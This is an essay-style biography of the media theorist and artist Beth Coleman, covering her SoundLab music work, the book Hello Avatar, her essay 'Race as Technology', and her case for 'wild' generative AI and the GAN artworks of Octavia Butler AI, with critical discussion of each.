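# Beth Coleman: media theorist, artist and professor of data and cities

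## Literary training, SoundLab and the years at MIT

Beth Coleman, born in 1969, is an American media theorist and artist at the University of Toronto, where she works on artificial intelligence, urban data and art made with generative software. She taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2005 to 2011, then at the University of Waterloo in Ontario before moving to Toronto. Her current rank is slightly unclear because the University of Toronto Mississauga page *Beth Coleman* has "Professor" in its heading and "associate professor" in its text.

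Coleman trained in literature, taking a BA at Yale in 1991 and, according to Columbia University's *Beth Coleman*, a PhD in comparative literature at New York University in 2004. In the early 1990s she also worked as a copy editor at the *Village Voice*, the New York weekly. Comparative literature studies works across languages and art forms, and includes a good deal of theory about how a sign or an image stands in for a thing. Coleman applied this approach to machines. In writing about software worlds, she began one chapter with Leon Battista Alberti's Renaissance treatise on painting and another with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map. Her training prepared her to ask what a technology represents, and for whom, but prepared her less well to count how many people use it, which a reviewer later complained about.

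### SoundLab

SoundLab, the roving series of sound and multimedia events that made Coleman's name in New York, developed while she was working on her doctorate. Reeve (2012), in *Hello Avatar*, quotes her as "going to class by day and staying up all night making music", and names one co-founder, the artist Howard Goldkrand. Electronic Arts Intermix names Coleman and Goldkrand as the directors and dates the group to 1995. But e-flux's *SoundLab* adds a third founder, Paul D. Miller, who performs as DJ Spooky. The accounts are compatible if Miller helped to start the weekly nights while Coleman and Goldkrand ran the project and its record label for longer. K. Verlag's *Reality Was Whatever Happened* credits Coleman and Goldkrand with leading it for a decade.

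The weekly nights began at the House of Ouch, a tiny walk-up in Chinatown. Later parties moved between secret venues, including the former space of Andy Warhol's Factory. Under Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, the city enforced its Cabaret Law, which required a licence for dancing, so promoters used temporary rooms.

At the House of Ouch, people sat on bean bags and listened to eclectic, often shapeless music while artists mixed projections live. Rhizome's *precious community*, written by a regular, compares these nights to the early raves because the crowd came from several scenes and no single fashion had taken over yet. The writer expected commerce to have ruined the big party that SoundLab threw in July 1996 in the vaults of the Brooklyn Bridge anchorage, but was won over. Each vault had its own music, and the sounds ran together in the passages between them, so listeners changed the mix by walking.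 Up to half the music seemed to be live. The installations included a table-top *Asteroids* video game in German and a huge white cloth embryo hanging between sheets of running water.

The account's author wrote it while listening to a webcast of that party and found the webcast lacking. The bass came through surprisingly well, but there were no rooms to wander through, nothing to see or smell, and the other listeners were invisible. Coleman's book, fifteen years later, is largely an argument that people had since found ways to feel one another's company over a network.

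The music was called illbient, from the hip-hop slang "ill" and "ambient". In *Matt E. Silver on Illbient, NYC Nightlife and the Biggest Bong* (2014), the journalist Laurent Fintoni describes it as "downtown meets electronics, hip hop and noise" and places it after the Brooklyn warehouse events of the early 1990s. Rich Panciera, a member of the SoundLab collective who performed as Lloop, explains his method in Red Bull Music Academy's *Rich Panciera, AKA Lloop, on Illbient* (2014). He put each component of a track on its own loop in a sampler, one loop to a key, so that any drum part could go with any bass line or melody. Then he wedged paper or party flyers into the keys to keep the loops running together. He performed at the mixing desk with guitar pedals, in the manner of dub, the Jamaican practice of remaking a recording by dropping some parts out and adding heavy echo to others. He welcomed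 the hiss that old cassettes brought into the samples, but engineers outside New York kept trying to remove it. Panciera thought they missed the point, because a recording of a piano is never a piano, so there is no natural sound to protect.

Panciera and his friends also called their dislike of stages "decentertainment". They thought musicians should watch the crowd, not the other way round, and on tour they asked to play from the sound engineer's booth, but promoters refused. Coleman may not have shared all of Panciera's methods and opinions, but the Anchorage party, where the audience wandered, was based on a similar idea.

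Coleman was SoundLab's house DJ, under the names DJ Singe and M. Singe. She played her first solo set with the collective in January 1996 and performed for the Whitney Museum's 1997 Biennial, a survey of current American art. Turbulence's *Beth Coleman* also lists festivals in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Istanbul, a collaboration with the conductor Butch Morris, and a spoken-word piece with Grisha Coleman called "Betty Man Takes a Stand". Her records, among them *Stereophonic Retina* and *Right Hand Door*, came out on SoundLab's label. She preferred planned structures to improvisation, and over time moved from turntables to audio software. She was therefore a composer as much as a party DJ, and she appears as a maker of music in Tara Rodgers's *Pink Noises* (2010), a book of twenty-four interviews with women in electronic music. In a review also titled *Pink Noises*, Keenan says Rodgers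 wanted to correct histories that had classed women's contributions as performance.

The project's full name was SoundLab Cultural Alchemy. Coleman and Goldkrand used "cultural alchemy" to mean work on "invisible structures," Electronic Arts Intermix's term for the relation of sound to a room and for buildings and communities as systems. Their *Mobile Stealth Unit (Pink Noise)* of 1999 was a workman's tricycle fitted with audio electronics, which they presented as an investigation of space through two-way transmission. They wrote about it in their chapter of *Sound Unbound* (2008), an anthology on sampling and digital music that Miller edited for the MIT Press.

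In 2004, after finishing her doctorate, Coleman spent nine months in Amsterdam as artist-in-residence at the Waag Society for Old and New Media. There she completed *Music Box*, an architectural installation with generative sound, in which a set of rules produces the music as it plays. Reeve connects the residency with City as Platform, the urban project Coleman later started in Amsterdam.

### MIT and *Hello Avatar*

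The media scholar Henry Jenkins met Coleman at Race in Digital Spaces, one of two conferences that MIT and the University of Southern California held in 2001 and 2002. She spoke on a plenary panel and performed as DJ Singe, with DJ Spooky among the other acts. Jenkins (2012) recalls the occasion in *It's 2012. Do You Know Where Your Avatar Is?* and says that he brought her to MIT. She was assistant professor of writing and new media there from 2005 to 2011, in the Program in Writing and Humanistic Studies and in Comparative Media Studies. New Books Network's *Hello Avatar* adds that she was faculty director of C3, an initiative on game culture and mobile media, but gives no dates. She published the essay "Race as Technology" in 2009, while at MIT.

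So does most of the work on *Hello Avatar: Rise of the Networked Generation*, which the MIT Press published at the end of 2011. The title comes from a line of code that The MIT Press Podcast's *Hello Avatar* (2023) describes as a small, friendly tool for programming "our virtual selves". Much of the book's material comes from Second Life, an online three-dimensional world in which users build their own bodies and surroundings. When Second Life was fashionable, Coleman and Jenkins debated its prospects on their blogs with the internet writer Clay Shirky, who doubted that it had much of a future. By 2012 Coleman had conceded to Jenkins that "Clay was right" and that Second Life was too hard to use and too "dorky" to hold a broad public. She still held that what people did there mattered to their lives, and the book makes that claim in a way that doesn't depend on the success of any one platform.

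An avatar is usually the figure that represents a player in a game. Coleman extends the term to any mediated form that stands in for a person among others, such as a Facebook page, a Twitter persona, a video call or a text message. She compares it to the *persona* of ancient Rome, the public face on which a citizen's reputation depended. In the abstract of *Hello Avatar*, a talk at Microsoft Research, she describes the avatar in this broader sense as a "gestalt of images, text, and multimedia".

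The other term is X-reality. In *Accelerated Contact*, Mock quotes the book's definition of it as "[a] continuum of exchanges between virtual and real spaces". Coleman's favourite comparison is the telephone. People think of a phone call as a conversation over a distance, not as a trip to a virtual place. She wants readers to think of online life in the same way, in contrast to the 1990s picture of cyberspace as a separate place for adventure where one left the body behind. She particularly disputes Sherry Turkle's *Life on the Screen* (1995), which described people "cycling through" different identities online. In the second part of the interview, Coleman told Jenkins that people use online personas to extend and help realise who they already are. She calls the feeling of being present with someone through a medium copresence, and she thinks that the more vivid it gets, the better people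 can act together. She therefore prefers the word "agents" to "users", who get used, in a phrase she borrows from the scholar Wendy Chun.

The hardest case in the book is that of Gy, the subject of its third chapter, a Frenchman who belonged to a sex-play group whose members acted out assault, killing and cannibalism through their avatars. Coleman interviewed him and prints the exchange as a chat transcript. She compares him with Mr. Bungle, the character in "A Rape in Cyberspace", an essay that her *Village Voice* colleague Julian Dibbell wrote in the early 1990s about a sexual assault in an online community. Coleman reads the essay as early evidence that actions online have consequences in people's lives, though readers have often taken it as a warning about the unbridled id. She thinks Gy's case adds a change of scale, because anyone with a search engine can now find an extreme subculture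 and join in, so transgression is no longer exceptional.

Wilson (2011), in *Book and Software Reviews*, argued that the case "directly contradicts" the idea that the virtual and the real have come together. He thought Second Life looked so crude and so unlike real surroundings that its unreality was probably the attraction. In his view, Gy could treat his desires as normal there because nothing about the place was normal.

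I think the objection half succeeds, is what a fair reader might say, but it helps to separate two claims that Coleman runs together.

One claim is that what happens online is a real event in someone's life. Blocky graphics don't make it unreal, just as a thin voice on the line doesn't make a phone call imaginary. The other claim is that an online persona extends the person offline. Gy is awkward evidence for this, since Mock observes that he does virtually what he most likely would not do in life. This is close to what Turkle had described, a separate place for trying out another self.

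Coleman's own avatar raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Hapi was a small white robot that she designed with the artist Jenny Mu to be "happily free of race, gender, or even humanness". She had found the available realistic bodies a burden, and she needed a figure that strangers would talk to without aggression or sexual advances. She calls Hapi a strategic extension of herself, and it plainly was one in her research, but it worked by leaving out traits that people respond to when they meet her in person.

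Coleman's definition of "avatar" may also be too broad. If every text message involves one, then the finding that avatars are everywhere more or less follows from the definition. The novelist Cory Doctorow had told her that he left some of his reading to students and his game-playing to his wife. Jenkins asked her whether one person could then be another's avatar, and how much control or identification the term required. Coleman answered that the arrangement was open and seemed to benefit both sides, but she did not say how much of either was required.

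Wilson also complained that he found nothing in the book on how many people used virtual worlds or how many soon left. Second Life was reportedly approaching 700,000 users a month in 2009, about 0.01 per cent of humanity. This is a fair criticism of the book's evidence but a much weaker one of its thesis, which Coleman had already applied to social media and phones. Facebook had 800 million users in 2011, according to Reeve. Wilson also disliked the "breathless attitude" of the prose and expected the book to date within a year or two.

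In 2013, Mock agreed that the book was "already an artifact" but was far warmer about it. The MIT Press had planned to publish it in 2010 under the subtitle *From Virtual Worlds to X-Reality*, and the world had changed by the time it came out. Mock admired it as something close to an artist's book, with its stories, yellow interview pages and notes in the margins. He also accepted its main observation, that people had begun to carry the screen's contents around with them rather than moving into the screen.

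Coleman's optimism is easier to fault now than her observation. Shakar (2011) opened his review of *Hello Avatar* with the technologist Jaron Lanier's complaint that social networks reduce people to "multiple-choice identities" while companies profit from what users give away. Coleman saw part of this. She interviewed Lanier for the book, and in 2012 she spoke of "data battles on the horizon" and said people needed to reclaim their data trails from companies such as Google and Facebook. But she did not explain how they would do it, and the agency she describes depends on platforms that other people own.

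By April 2012 Coleman had left MIT and was a faculty fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center. The biography with Jenkins's interview gives that title but not the dates of the fellowship. University of Toronto Mississauga lists two further research affiliations, without years or job titles: Microsoft Research New England and Data & Society, a New York research institute. Pioneer Works' *Beth Coleman* is undated, but it places her at Waterloo and includes Data & Society, so that affiliation began before she went to Toronto. The only clue to the date of her Microsoft Research affiliation is the *Hello Avatar* talk, for which the company billed her as a visitor from MIT.

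## The argument of "Race as Technology"

"Race as Technology" appeared in 2009 in a special issue of the film and media journal *Camera Obscura*. In it, Coleman asks readers to think of race as a tool that people use rather than a trait they have. The idea resembles her later account of the avatar as an extension of the person, but it is much harder to accept because people don't choose their race, and a great many have suffered because of the one others assigned to them. Coleman acknowledges both points but argues that people still have some room to act.

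### From trait to tool

Coleman defines technology broadly, going back to the Greek *techné*, meaning skill or craft. Techniques count as technology just as machines do, because both extend what a person can do. She draws on two theorists who treated tools as prostheses. Marshall McLuhan, writing in the 1960s, described media as extensions of the body and the senses. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler went further, retelling the myth in which Epimetheus hands out qualities to all the animals and has none left for humans, so Prometheus must steal fire for them. For Stiegler, there was never a complete human being who later acquired tools. Chun (2009) sums up his view in the introduction to the special issue, *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race*, as the idea that humans and technology evolve together. This supports Coleman's argument because, if people have no fixed nature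 underneath their techniques, race can't be part of that nature.

She returns several times to an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, a blind man walking with a cane. Bateson asked where the man's self stops: at his hand, halfway along the cane or at its tip? He thought the question a bad one, because the man, the cane and the street form a single circuit, and nobody can explain the walking by cutting it somewhere in the middle. Coleman wants race to work like the cane, as something outside the body with which a person finds a way around. (She later wanted something else from machines: Coleman, in *Technology of the Surround*, asks for AI "as a partner as opposed to a prosthetic".)

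Coleman next separates race from what she calls "the biological and genetic systems that have historically dominated its definition". She describes race as an "algorithm" inherited from the Enlightenment, a procedure that sorts people and makes their place in society look like a fact of birth. Part of the background comes from Michael Adas's history *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), which traces how Europeans came to rank other peoples by their machines and science, and to treat a supposed lack of either as a reason to rule them. Technology was therefore used to rank peoples long before anyone proposed that race was itself a technology.

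Coleman takes the idea of disinterested judgement from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant argues that someone who finds a thing beautiful takes pleasure in it without wanting to own or use it. Coleman asks whether people could see race this way, as "a disinterested object of our delight", and she hopes to move it toward "an aesthetic category of human being". She wants to suspend the verdict people usually reach when they see someone's race.

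Kant is an odd choice for Coleman to draw on, partly because he ranked human races in his own writing. His idea of disinterested judgment also seems to conflict with treating race as a tool, since a disinterested judge considers an object without wanting to use it. The two ideas are compatible if disinterest comes first, so that people gain some distance from race, see that other people made it, and then do something with it. Coleman's phrase "distance from the inherited logic of race" supports that reading. But the argument then has to go beyond delight, and she needs another standard for judging what people do with the tool.

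Coleman judges uses of race by an ethical standard. She calls race a "levered mechanism". A lever turns a small push into a large effect, in whichever direction someone pushes. Race has this leverage because so many people and institutions attach so much importance to it. She writes that if race is a hammer, what matters is whose hands it is in. Slaveholders and colonial governments used race to subjugate others, but Coleman thinks the same mechanism can serve freedom.

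She also distinguishes race as information from race as a tool. As information, race is a message that other people read from someone's skin or DNA and take to reveal what that person is. As a tool, it is something a person uses for a purpose. The two overlap, since Bateson's cane is a tool that is useful because it carries information. The difference may be in who receives the information. The blind man learns about the street through his cane, but race normally lets people in the street believe they have learned something about him.

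The soundest part of "Race as Technology" is that Coleman discusses the genomics debates without making her case against racism depend on their outcome. A later finding can undermine an argument that rests on genetics, and genetic data cannot settle how people ought to treat each other. In 2009, arguing that race has no genetic basis was a shaky approach. Chun describes how many humanities scholars had relied on the post-war scientific consensus that race had no physical existence, and how new genetic research on ancestry and disease then caught them off guard. Coleman asks readers to act courageously against oppression, whether they or other people suffer it, and that duty holds whatever geneticists find.

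### Obama in Philadelphia, and the women of Algiers

Coleman's main American case is the speech on race that Barack Obama gave in Philadelphia in March 2008, during his first campaign for president. Television news had been replaying angry sermons by his former pastor, Jeremiah Wright, and Obama's opponents were using them to question his loyalties. Obama responded by talking about race at length. He condemned Wright's remarks but would not disown him, and he presented his family, with a Kenyan father and a white mother from Kansas, as an example of a union that Americans were still perfecting.

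Obama's tool in this case is his racial identity, as he presented it to his listeners. In Coleman's reading, he made his Black body conspicuous and let it recede within the same speech, so that people saw a Black man without having already decided what that meant. She qualifies this slightly, writing that there was "no prejudgment, or at least much less prejudgment", but claims with less qualification that Obama "changed the body politic".

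The gain lasted long enough for the campaign. The speech's careful balance held for about six weeks, until Wright repeated his views in public at the end of April and Obama broke with him, but Obama still won in November. The wider change in perception is much harder to find. Rumours that Obama was not American by birth followed him into office, and in 2011 he released his full birth certificate to answer them. Coleman was writing too early to know about that, but she still treated one successful speech as evidence of how a whole country sees.

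The other case comes from *The Battle of Algiers* (1966), Gillo Pontecorvo's film about the 1950s uprising against French rule. Three Algerian women take off their veils, change their hair and put on make-up and European clothes. At the checkpoints around the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, French soldiers stop Algerian men but flirt with the women and let them pass. The women carry bombs through the checkpoints and leave them in places where French civilians gather.

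Here the tool is the look of a Frenchwoman, combined with the soldiers' confidence that they can recognize an Algerian by sight. The women use it for the National Liberation Front, the movement fighting for independence. Coleman looks beyond passing for white and asks what it would mean to pass for something in between, "neither white nor 'native'", that disrupts both.

The gain lasts only until the soldiers catch on. Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist who joined the Algerian side, wrote that once the French did, women went back to the veil and carried weapons under it. This fits Coleman's picture of race as something people operate and adjust, but the example fits her ethics less well, because the bombs kill people in a milk bar, and Pontecorvo shows the customers' faces before the explosion. Describing race as a tool explains how the women got through the checkpoint, but judging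 whether they should have planted the bombs requires an argument about political violence.

The two cases also conflict. Obama's speech works, in Coleman's account, because listeners give up some of their prejudgment, but the women's disguise works because the soldiers keep theirs. A guard with no fixed idea of what an Algerian looks like would have searched everyone's bag. If race is effective as a tool because of what other people believe about it, then the person using it depends on the beliefs that Coleman hopes to dissolve.

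### Who gets to hold the tool

A person cannot put race down as they would a hammer, because people classify one another by race whether or not anyone chooses to use it as a tool. Coleman does not deny this, and says that the "reality effects" of race persist even for someone who understands that it is not a biological fact. She also writes that being in flux between positions can be more dangerous than knowing one's place, even when that place is the lowest in society. At the checkpoint, for example, an Algerian woman whom the soldiers recognised would have been in far more danger than one who had stayed at home.

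In the blog post *Coleman's Politics, and her Prosthetics* (2011), a university student thought this talk of risk sounded uncomfortably like a conservative excuse for not helping the poor. The post also raises the better objection that a prosthesis usually replaces something missing, so Coleman's use of the word could imply that Black people lack something. Fanon recalls a disabled veteran who advised Fanon's brother to get used to his colour as the veteran had got used to his stump, and Fanon refused to accept "that amputation". The student thought Coleman did not mean that Black people in particular lack something, because in her view every human being is incomplete without tools. A reader of Stiegler might reply that everyone needs tools, but only some people have had one forced on them by others.

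Chun's introduction mentions Coleman only to present her essay alongside the other four. It shares the essay's main move, from asking what race is to asking what people do with it, but puts more weight on constraint. Chun describes race as a technique that a person uses "even as one is used by it", and she argues that individuals can't simply decide to make it do different things. She cites the historian Grace Elizabeth Hale on the railways of the American South in the late nineteenth century, where well-dressed Black passengers in first-class cars upset white people's assumption that Black people were poor and uneducated. Their clothes and manners did something like what the disguise did in Algiers. White southerners responded with segregation, which tied race to where a person could sit, so dressing well was little help.

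Chun also gives the example of the doll test, psychological evidence that helped to overturn school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. People have since used the same evidence to defend separate schooling, arguing that Black children would develop a stronger identity there.

The sociologist Alana Lentin answers Coleman by name, and at some length, in *Race as a technology* (2022). Lentin had already defined race as a technology for managing human difference, whose main goal is to maintain white supremacy. She objects that Coleman concentrates on racial biology, when colonial states also sorted people by religion, culture and geography. Taking biology away therefore removes only one basis for race. Chun's history of race also suggests this. It is a serious gap in Coleman's essay, because Coleman treats the break with biology as the step that frees race for other uses.

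Lentin adds that race "has always constrained, never freed". That is too strong, and she herself concedes a little earlier that people can use race in projects that resist power. She also treats Obama as Coleman's model and does not discuss the Algerian women, although she quotes the question about passing for neither white nor "native". She is more persuasive when she calls Coleman's reading of Obama naive and points out that he went on to exercise American military power, in Somalia for example. A politician can use race skilfully on his own behalf and leave the wider system much as it was. Coleman's two cases support only the narrower claim that people can sometimes turn a classification against those who impose it, usually for a short time and at some danger to themselves.

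Lentin prefers the account of the philosopher Falguni Sheth, whose book *Towards a Political Philosophy of Race* also appeared in 2009. Sheth argues that the state uses race as a tool. Its laws pick out people who seem "unruly", sort them into races and conceal the violence of doing so. Sheth bases this account on Martin Heidegger, as Chun does in part. Lentin and the art historian Megan Driscoll, in *Introduction to No Template* (2022), read Coleman as a follower of Heidegger too. But Coleman's sources are Stiegler and McLuhan, and she treats race as a lever that works for whoever pushes it, which is about as neutral as a tool can be. This conflicts with Heidegger's warning that people are most in technology's power when they regard it as neutral.

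The sociologist Ruha Benjamin's *Innovating inequity* (2016) responds to David Theo Goldberg's book *Are We Postracial Yet?* and mentions Coleman only in an endnote, which briefly contrasts their approaches. Coleman asks readers to disconnect race from biology, whereas Benjamin studies how current science and technology keep reconnecting them. One of her examples is the spirometer, a device that measures lung capacity. Doctors had long believed that lung function differed by race, and the machine has a button to "correct" for it. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer facing claims from 15,000 asbestos workers used that correction to make it harder for Black workers to qualify for compensation, regardless of what those workers thought about race.

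In the year Coleman's essay came out, the UK Border Agency began testing the DNA of asylum seekers, mostly East Africans, to check whether people who said they were Somali might be Kenyan. The agency paused the project but did not rule out something similar in future, even though geneticists had told it that the method was unsound because genes do not follow national borders. This supports Coleman's decision not to rest her case on genetics. It gives much less reason for optimism about individual agency, because the applicants could do little with race except submit to the test.

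Benjamin's account of postracialism, the belief that society has moved beyond race, also bears on the Obama case, though she does not discuss his speech. She argues that racism survives by dropping its explicit language, as when voter ID laws replace violent intimidation at the polls. If she is right, race can recede from view while its effects continue and become harder to challenge. Benjamin also thinks the tool can work in other directions. In another note, she cites Alondra Nelson's research on the use of genomics in reconciliation projects and claims for reparations.

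Coleman's own answer to the problem of classification relies on speed. Drawing on the critic James Snead's theory of blackness as repetition, she finds that the value and visible signs of race keep changing. Someone who keeps moving can stay ahead of those who want to fix her in place, an idea that fits Coleman's work as a DJ. Driscoll reports an objection by John Landreville, from the 2022 journal issue she introduced. He grants that Coleman recognises how white societies turned Black bodies themselves into instruments, but he thinks she gives too little attention to the way blackness circulates apart from any individual. A song, gesture or video clip can spread quickly without giving the person who made it any more freedom to move.

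## The case for wild AI and the art made from it

In "Technology of the Surround", which the journal *Catalyst* published in 2021, Coleman turns from the ways people sort one another by race to the software that now does much of the sorting. She wants "to make AI more wild, not less", whereas critics of biased AI usually ask for more control over it. By wild she means able to generate possibilities instead of repeating what already exists. She doubts that transparency and accountability will reduce harm much if the purpose of the systems stays the same. For a fellowship project at the Jackman Humanities Institute in Toronto, she described wanting to move away from correcting AI and "toward the generative".

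### Labelled dogs and a self-taught Go player

Supervised learning begins with people labelling a large set of examples. Coleman takes her account of it from a 2015 *Nature* article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who describe a system that can tell Samoyeds, which are large, fluffy white dogs, from white wolves. The system gives each photograph a score for every category. A formula measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and the system adjusts its weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions, to reduce the error. After enough training, it can sort unlabelled photographs, whatever the animal's pose or the lighting.

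Coleman argues that the program learns only where people drew the line between wolves and dogs, and could never learn that wolves are wild. This hardly matters for dogs, and she accepts that sorting has its uses, such as spotting pneumonia on an X-ray. But when companies use the same procedure to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, the program learns "to replicate as the future the conditions of the past", even if no one intends harm. She calls this a "fundamentally binary logic", which is slightly inaccurate, because the scores are graded and a designer chooses the cut-off. Moving it changes who gets the loan even if the data and training stay the same.

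She also argues that more diverse training sets or more open algorithms won't fix the problem. For loans she is largely right. If past lenders turned down creditworthy Black applicants and the labels record them as bad risks, adding more applicants with the same kind of labels only reinforces the mistake. Face analysis is a harder case for her. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The programs were failing at their intended task, and better data can reduce errors like that. Coleman could reply that a face scanner that works equally well on everyone may still be a tool for policing some people more than others. That is a good reply, but it is about the scanner's purpose and would apply however the scanner was trained.

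Coleman's alternative is unsupervised learning, in which a program receives unlabeled examples and groups them by similarities it finds itself, so the groups may differ from the ones people would have made. Her main example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It studied no human games, but began with random moves, played against itself for three days and arrived at strategies outside the traditional ones.

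Coleman knows that AlphaGo Zero uses reinforcement learning, but she treats this as a form of unsupervised learning, whereas computer scientists usually class the two separately. A program that groups unlabelled pictures gets no score for doing it well, while AlphaGo Zero gets one at the end of every game because the rules of Go determine who won. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and after the game it adjusts its network to predict both the moves that the search rated best and the eventual winner. It therefore trains on right answers that it produces itself. Coleman says plainly that people supplied the rules and the goal, but the sentence she quotes from AlphaGo Zero's designers contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning and doesn't mention learning without a goal.

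The distinction matters to Coleman's argument. AlphaGo Zero could ignore human precedent because it could test any idea by playing it out under rules that determine the winner. No such rules determine whether a portrait or a lending decision succeeds. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Coleman's, that a machine can go beyond what people have done where it can measure success without relying on what they did.

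Suppose someone trains an image generator without such a measure, using 100 unlabelled portraits, 80 of light-skinned sitters and 20 of dark-skinned ones. If the program fits the set well, about 80 per cent of the portraits it generates will also show light-skinned sitters, even though every face may be new and a few may combine features in ways that no painter had tried. Removing the labels removes one way for people's judgements to enter the system, but they still enter through the choice of pictures.

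Real image generators can also exaggerate imbalances in their training data. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes a 2024 result in which women made up about 10 per cent of the people generated for the prompt "engineer", compared with 25 per cent in the training data.

Coleman discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after Twitter users taught it racism, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. As Coleman says, it picked up racism and sexism without anyone having to label sentences as racist or sexist. She responds by imagining that GPT-3 had been trained on Frantz Fanon and the rest of anti-colonial literature, which is smaller than the internet "but plenty big". Then, she writes, "it might speak a different language".

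It probably would. But the reply implies that a model's output depends heavily on the training data somebody chose, which is close to the remedy she had dismissed a few pages earlier. The two positions are consistent if she objects only to adding variety to a system whose purpose stays the same, and would welcome different data chosen for a different purpose. Even so, a model trained on Fanon would reproduce patterns from Fanon, and so would repeat the past, though perhaps a much better one.

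Five years later, image generators still reflect their builders' choices. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with prompts that hinted at race through a place, an occupation or a surname, using 50 variants of each. They sorted the resulting images by race, compared the proportions with public demographic data and measured skin tone separately. Imagen over-represented people classified as white more than the other two did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied. Stable Diffusion differed most overall from the census figures but had the widest range of skin tones.

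These generators learn from pictures with captions, so they fall between Coleman's two types and can't settle her argument about labels. The results do bear on her question of what people want AI to do. A generator that matched the census exactly for each occupation would reproduce present inequalities in who does which job, and one that showed a wider range of people might score worse. To get these results, Mucher and colleagues also had to classify faces by race, the kind of sorting that Coleman distrusts. She accepts the need for it in practice, conceding in her conclusion that "the need to audit persists" and that developers must still write datasheets, documents that record where a dataset came from and what it contains.

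### The fort and the surround

Coleman's title comes from *The Undercommons* (2013), in which Stefano Harney and Fred Moten picture colonial power as a fort. They call everything outside it the surround, including the people colonial power can't govern. Coleman links these people to the maroons, who escaped slavery and lived hidden in the swamps and forests of the Americas. She takes from Harney and Moten the idea that being hard to place, and so hard to govern, can be a kind of freedom.

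Coleman has her own terms for the two opposing sides. The "colonial sublime" is power that ranks some lives above others and keeps hiding how it does so, until the ranking seems natural. She compares it to a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't. "Black techné" is the skill with which Black artists, political movements and ordinary people have escaped the places assigned to them, often by repeating something and changing it as they go. She now says that race as technology is one form of Black techné.

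The philosopher Luciana Parisi gives Coleman a different way to think about machines. Parisi calls AI alien, meaning that people made it but its reasoning may not stay within their purposes. Coleman uses this idea to turn against the concept of the prosthesis, which she had found useful in 2009. A prosthesis is an appendage that serves a master, and she thinks Western thought has treated many people the same way.

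Coleman takes the claim that things have no fixed boundaries before they meet from Karen Barad, a feminist theorist who draws on the physicist Niels Bohr. Barad calls such a meeting an "intra-action". Light behaves as a wave in one experiment and as a particle in another, so Bohr saw the apparatus as part of what it measures. Coleman would like people to think of social categories in the same way, as results of an encounter rather than facts that precede it. The analogy works quite well for a classifier, since the same applicant can be a good risk or a bad one depending on the cut-off. But experiments on light can't show that race or gender is indeterminate, and there are better arguments for that from history.

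A more serious difficulty is that Coleman uses "surround" for two different situations. In Harney and Moten, the surround is where people go to escape. In much of her own essay, it is a mass of sensors and automated decisions that has closed in on people who can't get out, and she defines a technology of the surround as "both ubiquitous and unregulated". Being ungovernable helps maroons because they are the ones who get free. If nobody can govern a lending algorithm, the company that owns it gains and the applicant is worse off. Coleman anticipates part of this problem when she imagines a reader objecting that Black freedom can't be equated with "mindless machines". She agrees completely, and recalls that the maroons were fleeing slaveholders who treated people as machines. She still returns to the comparison, because she thinks a technology outside anyone's command might upset the old categories,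 but she does not explain why this would help the people those categories had hurt.

### Octavia Butler AI

Coleman was already trying the idea on images when the essay came out. Google's *Historical AMI Research Awardees* lists her 2020 award from Artists + Machine Intelligence, the company's programme for art made with machine learning. Her project was an AI system based on the worlds of Octavia Butler, the African American science fiction writer, and she proposed to use unsupervised learning instead of the usual prediction. The system was meant "to evoke wonder and delight", which recalls the delight she had borrowed from Kant for her essay on race.

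Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy, published between 1987 and 1989, follows Lilith Iyapo, who wakes after centuries of sleep among the Oankali, aliens who have taken over a ruined Earth. They save the remaining humans but want to merge the two species, and the humans have little power to refuse. The trilogy suits an artist who wants AI as a partner, partly because Butler makes the partnership so uncomfortable. At the opening of Coleman's exhibition, the technoscience scholar Michelle Murphy compared AI to Butler's aliens, quoting Butler's phrase "horror and beauty in rare combination", according to the Toronto student newspaper The Varsity.

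Coleman used a set of Afrofuturist pictures from the internet to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Afrofuturist art imagines Black futures through science fiction and technology.

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mix of generated images and real ones from the training set, and gives each image x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log D(x) over the real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over the generated ones, which rewards high numbers for real images and low numbers for generated ones. It adjusts the generator to produce images that receive higher numbers. As both networks improve, the generated images become more convincing.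 Nobody has to label what an image shows, because training only requires a record of which images were generated, and the program already has one.

In theory the contest ends when generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can only guess, giving each image a probability of 1/2 of being real. A perfect GAN trained on the hundred portraits would therefore keep the 80 to 20 split. In practice GANs often drop the rarer kinds of image altogether. Nothing in the method moves the images away from the training data, so the most important decision in Octavia Butler AI was probably Coleman's choice of Afrofuturist pictures, which amounts to a visual version of giving GPT-3 Fanon's writing.

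She made three series. Black Research Network's *Octavia Butler, aliens and more* (2023) describes the Alice series as soft and painterly, like oils, with a Black feminine figure merging into non-human ones. Coleman later made oil paintings from it. The Oceanic series uses the same model with sea creatures and vivid colours. For BPP, named after the Black Panther Party, she created a model that produces landscapes with historical figures worked into them, and she arranged the images in groups. The blurred bodies suit the subject, because a GAN that can't quite separate a woman from something else produces figures much like the human-alien hybrids the Oankali want to create. They also fit Coleman's wish to get away from fixed categories. But she chose the training pictures and curated the results, and it is hard to say how much of the strangeness would remain if someone else had made those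 choices.

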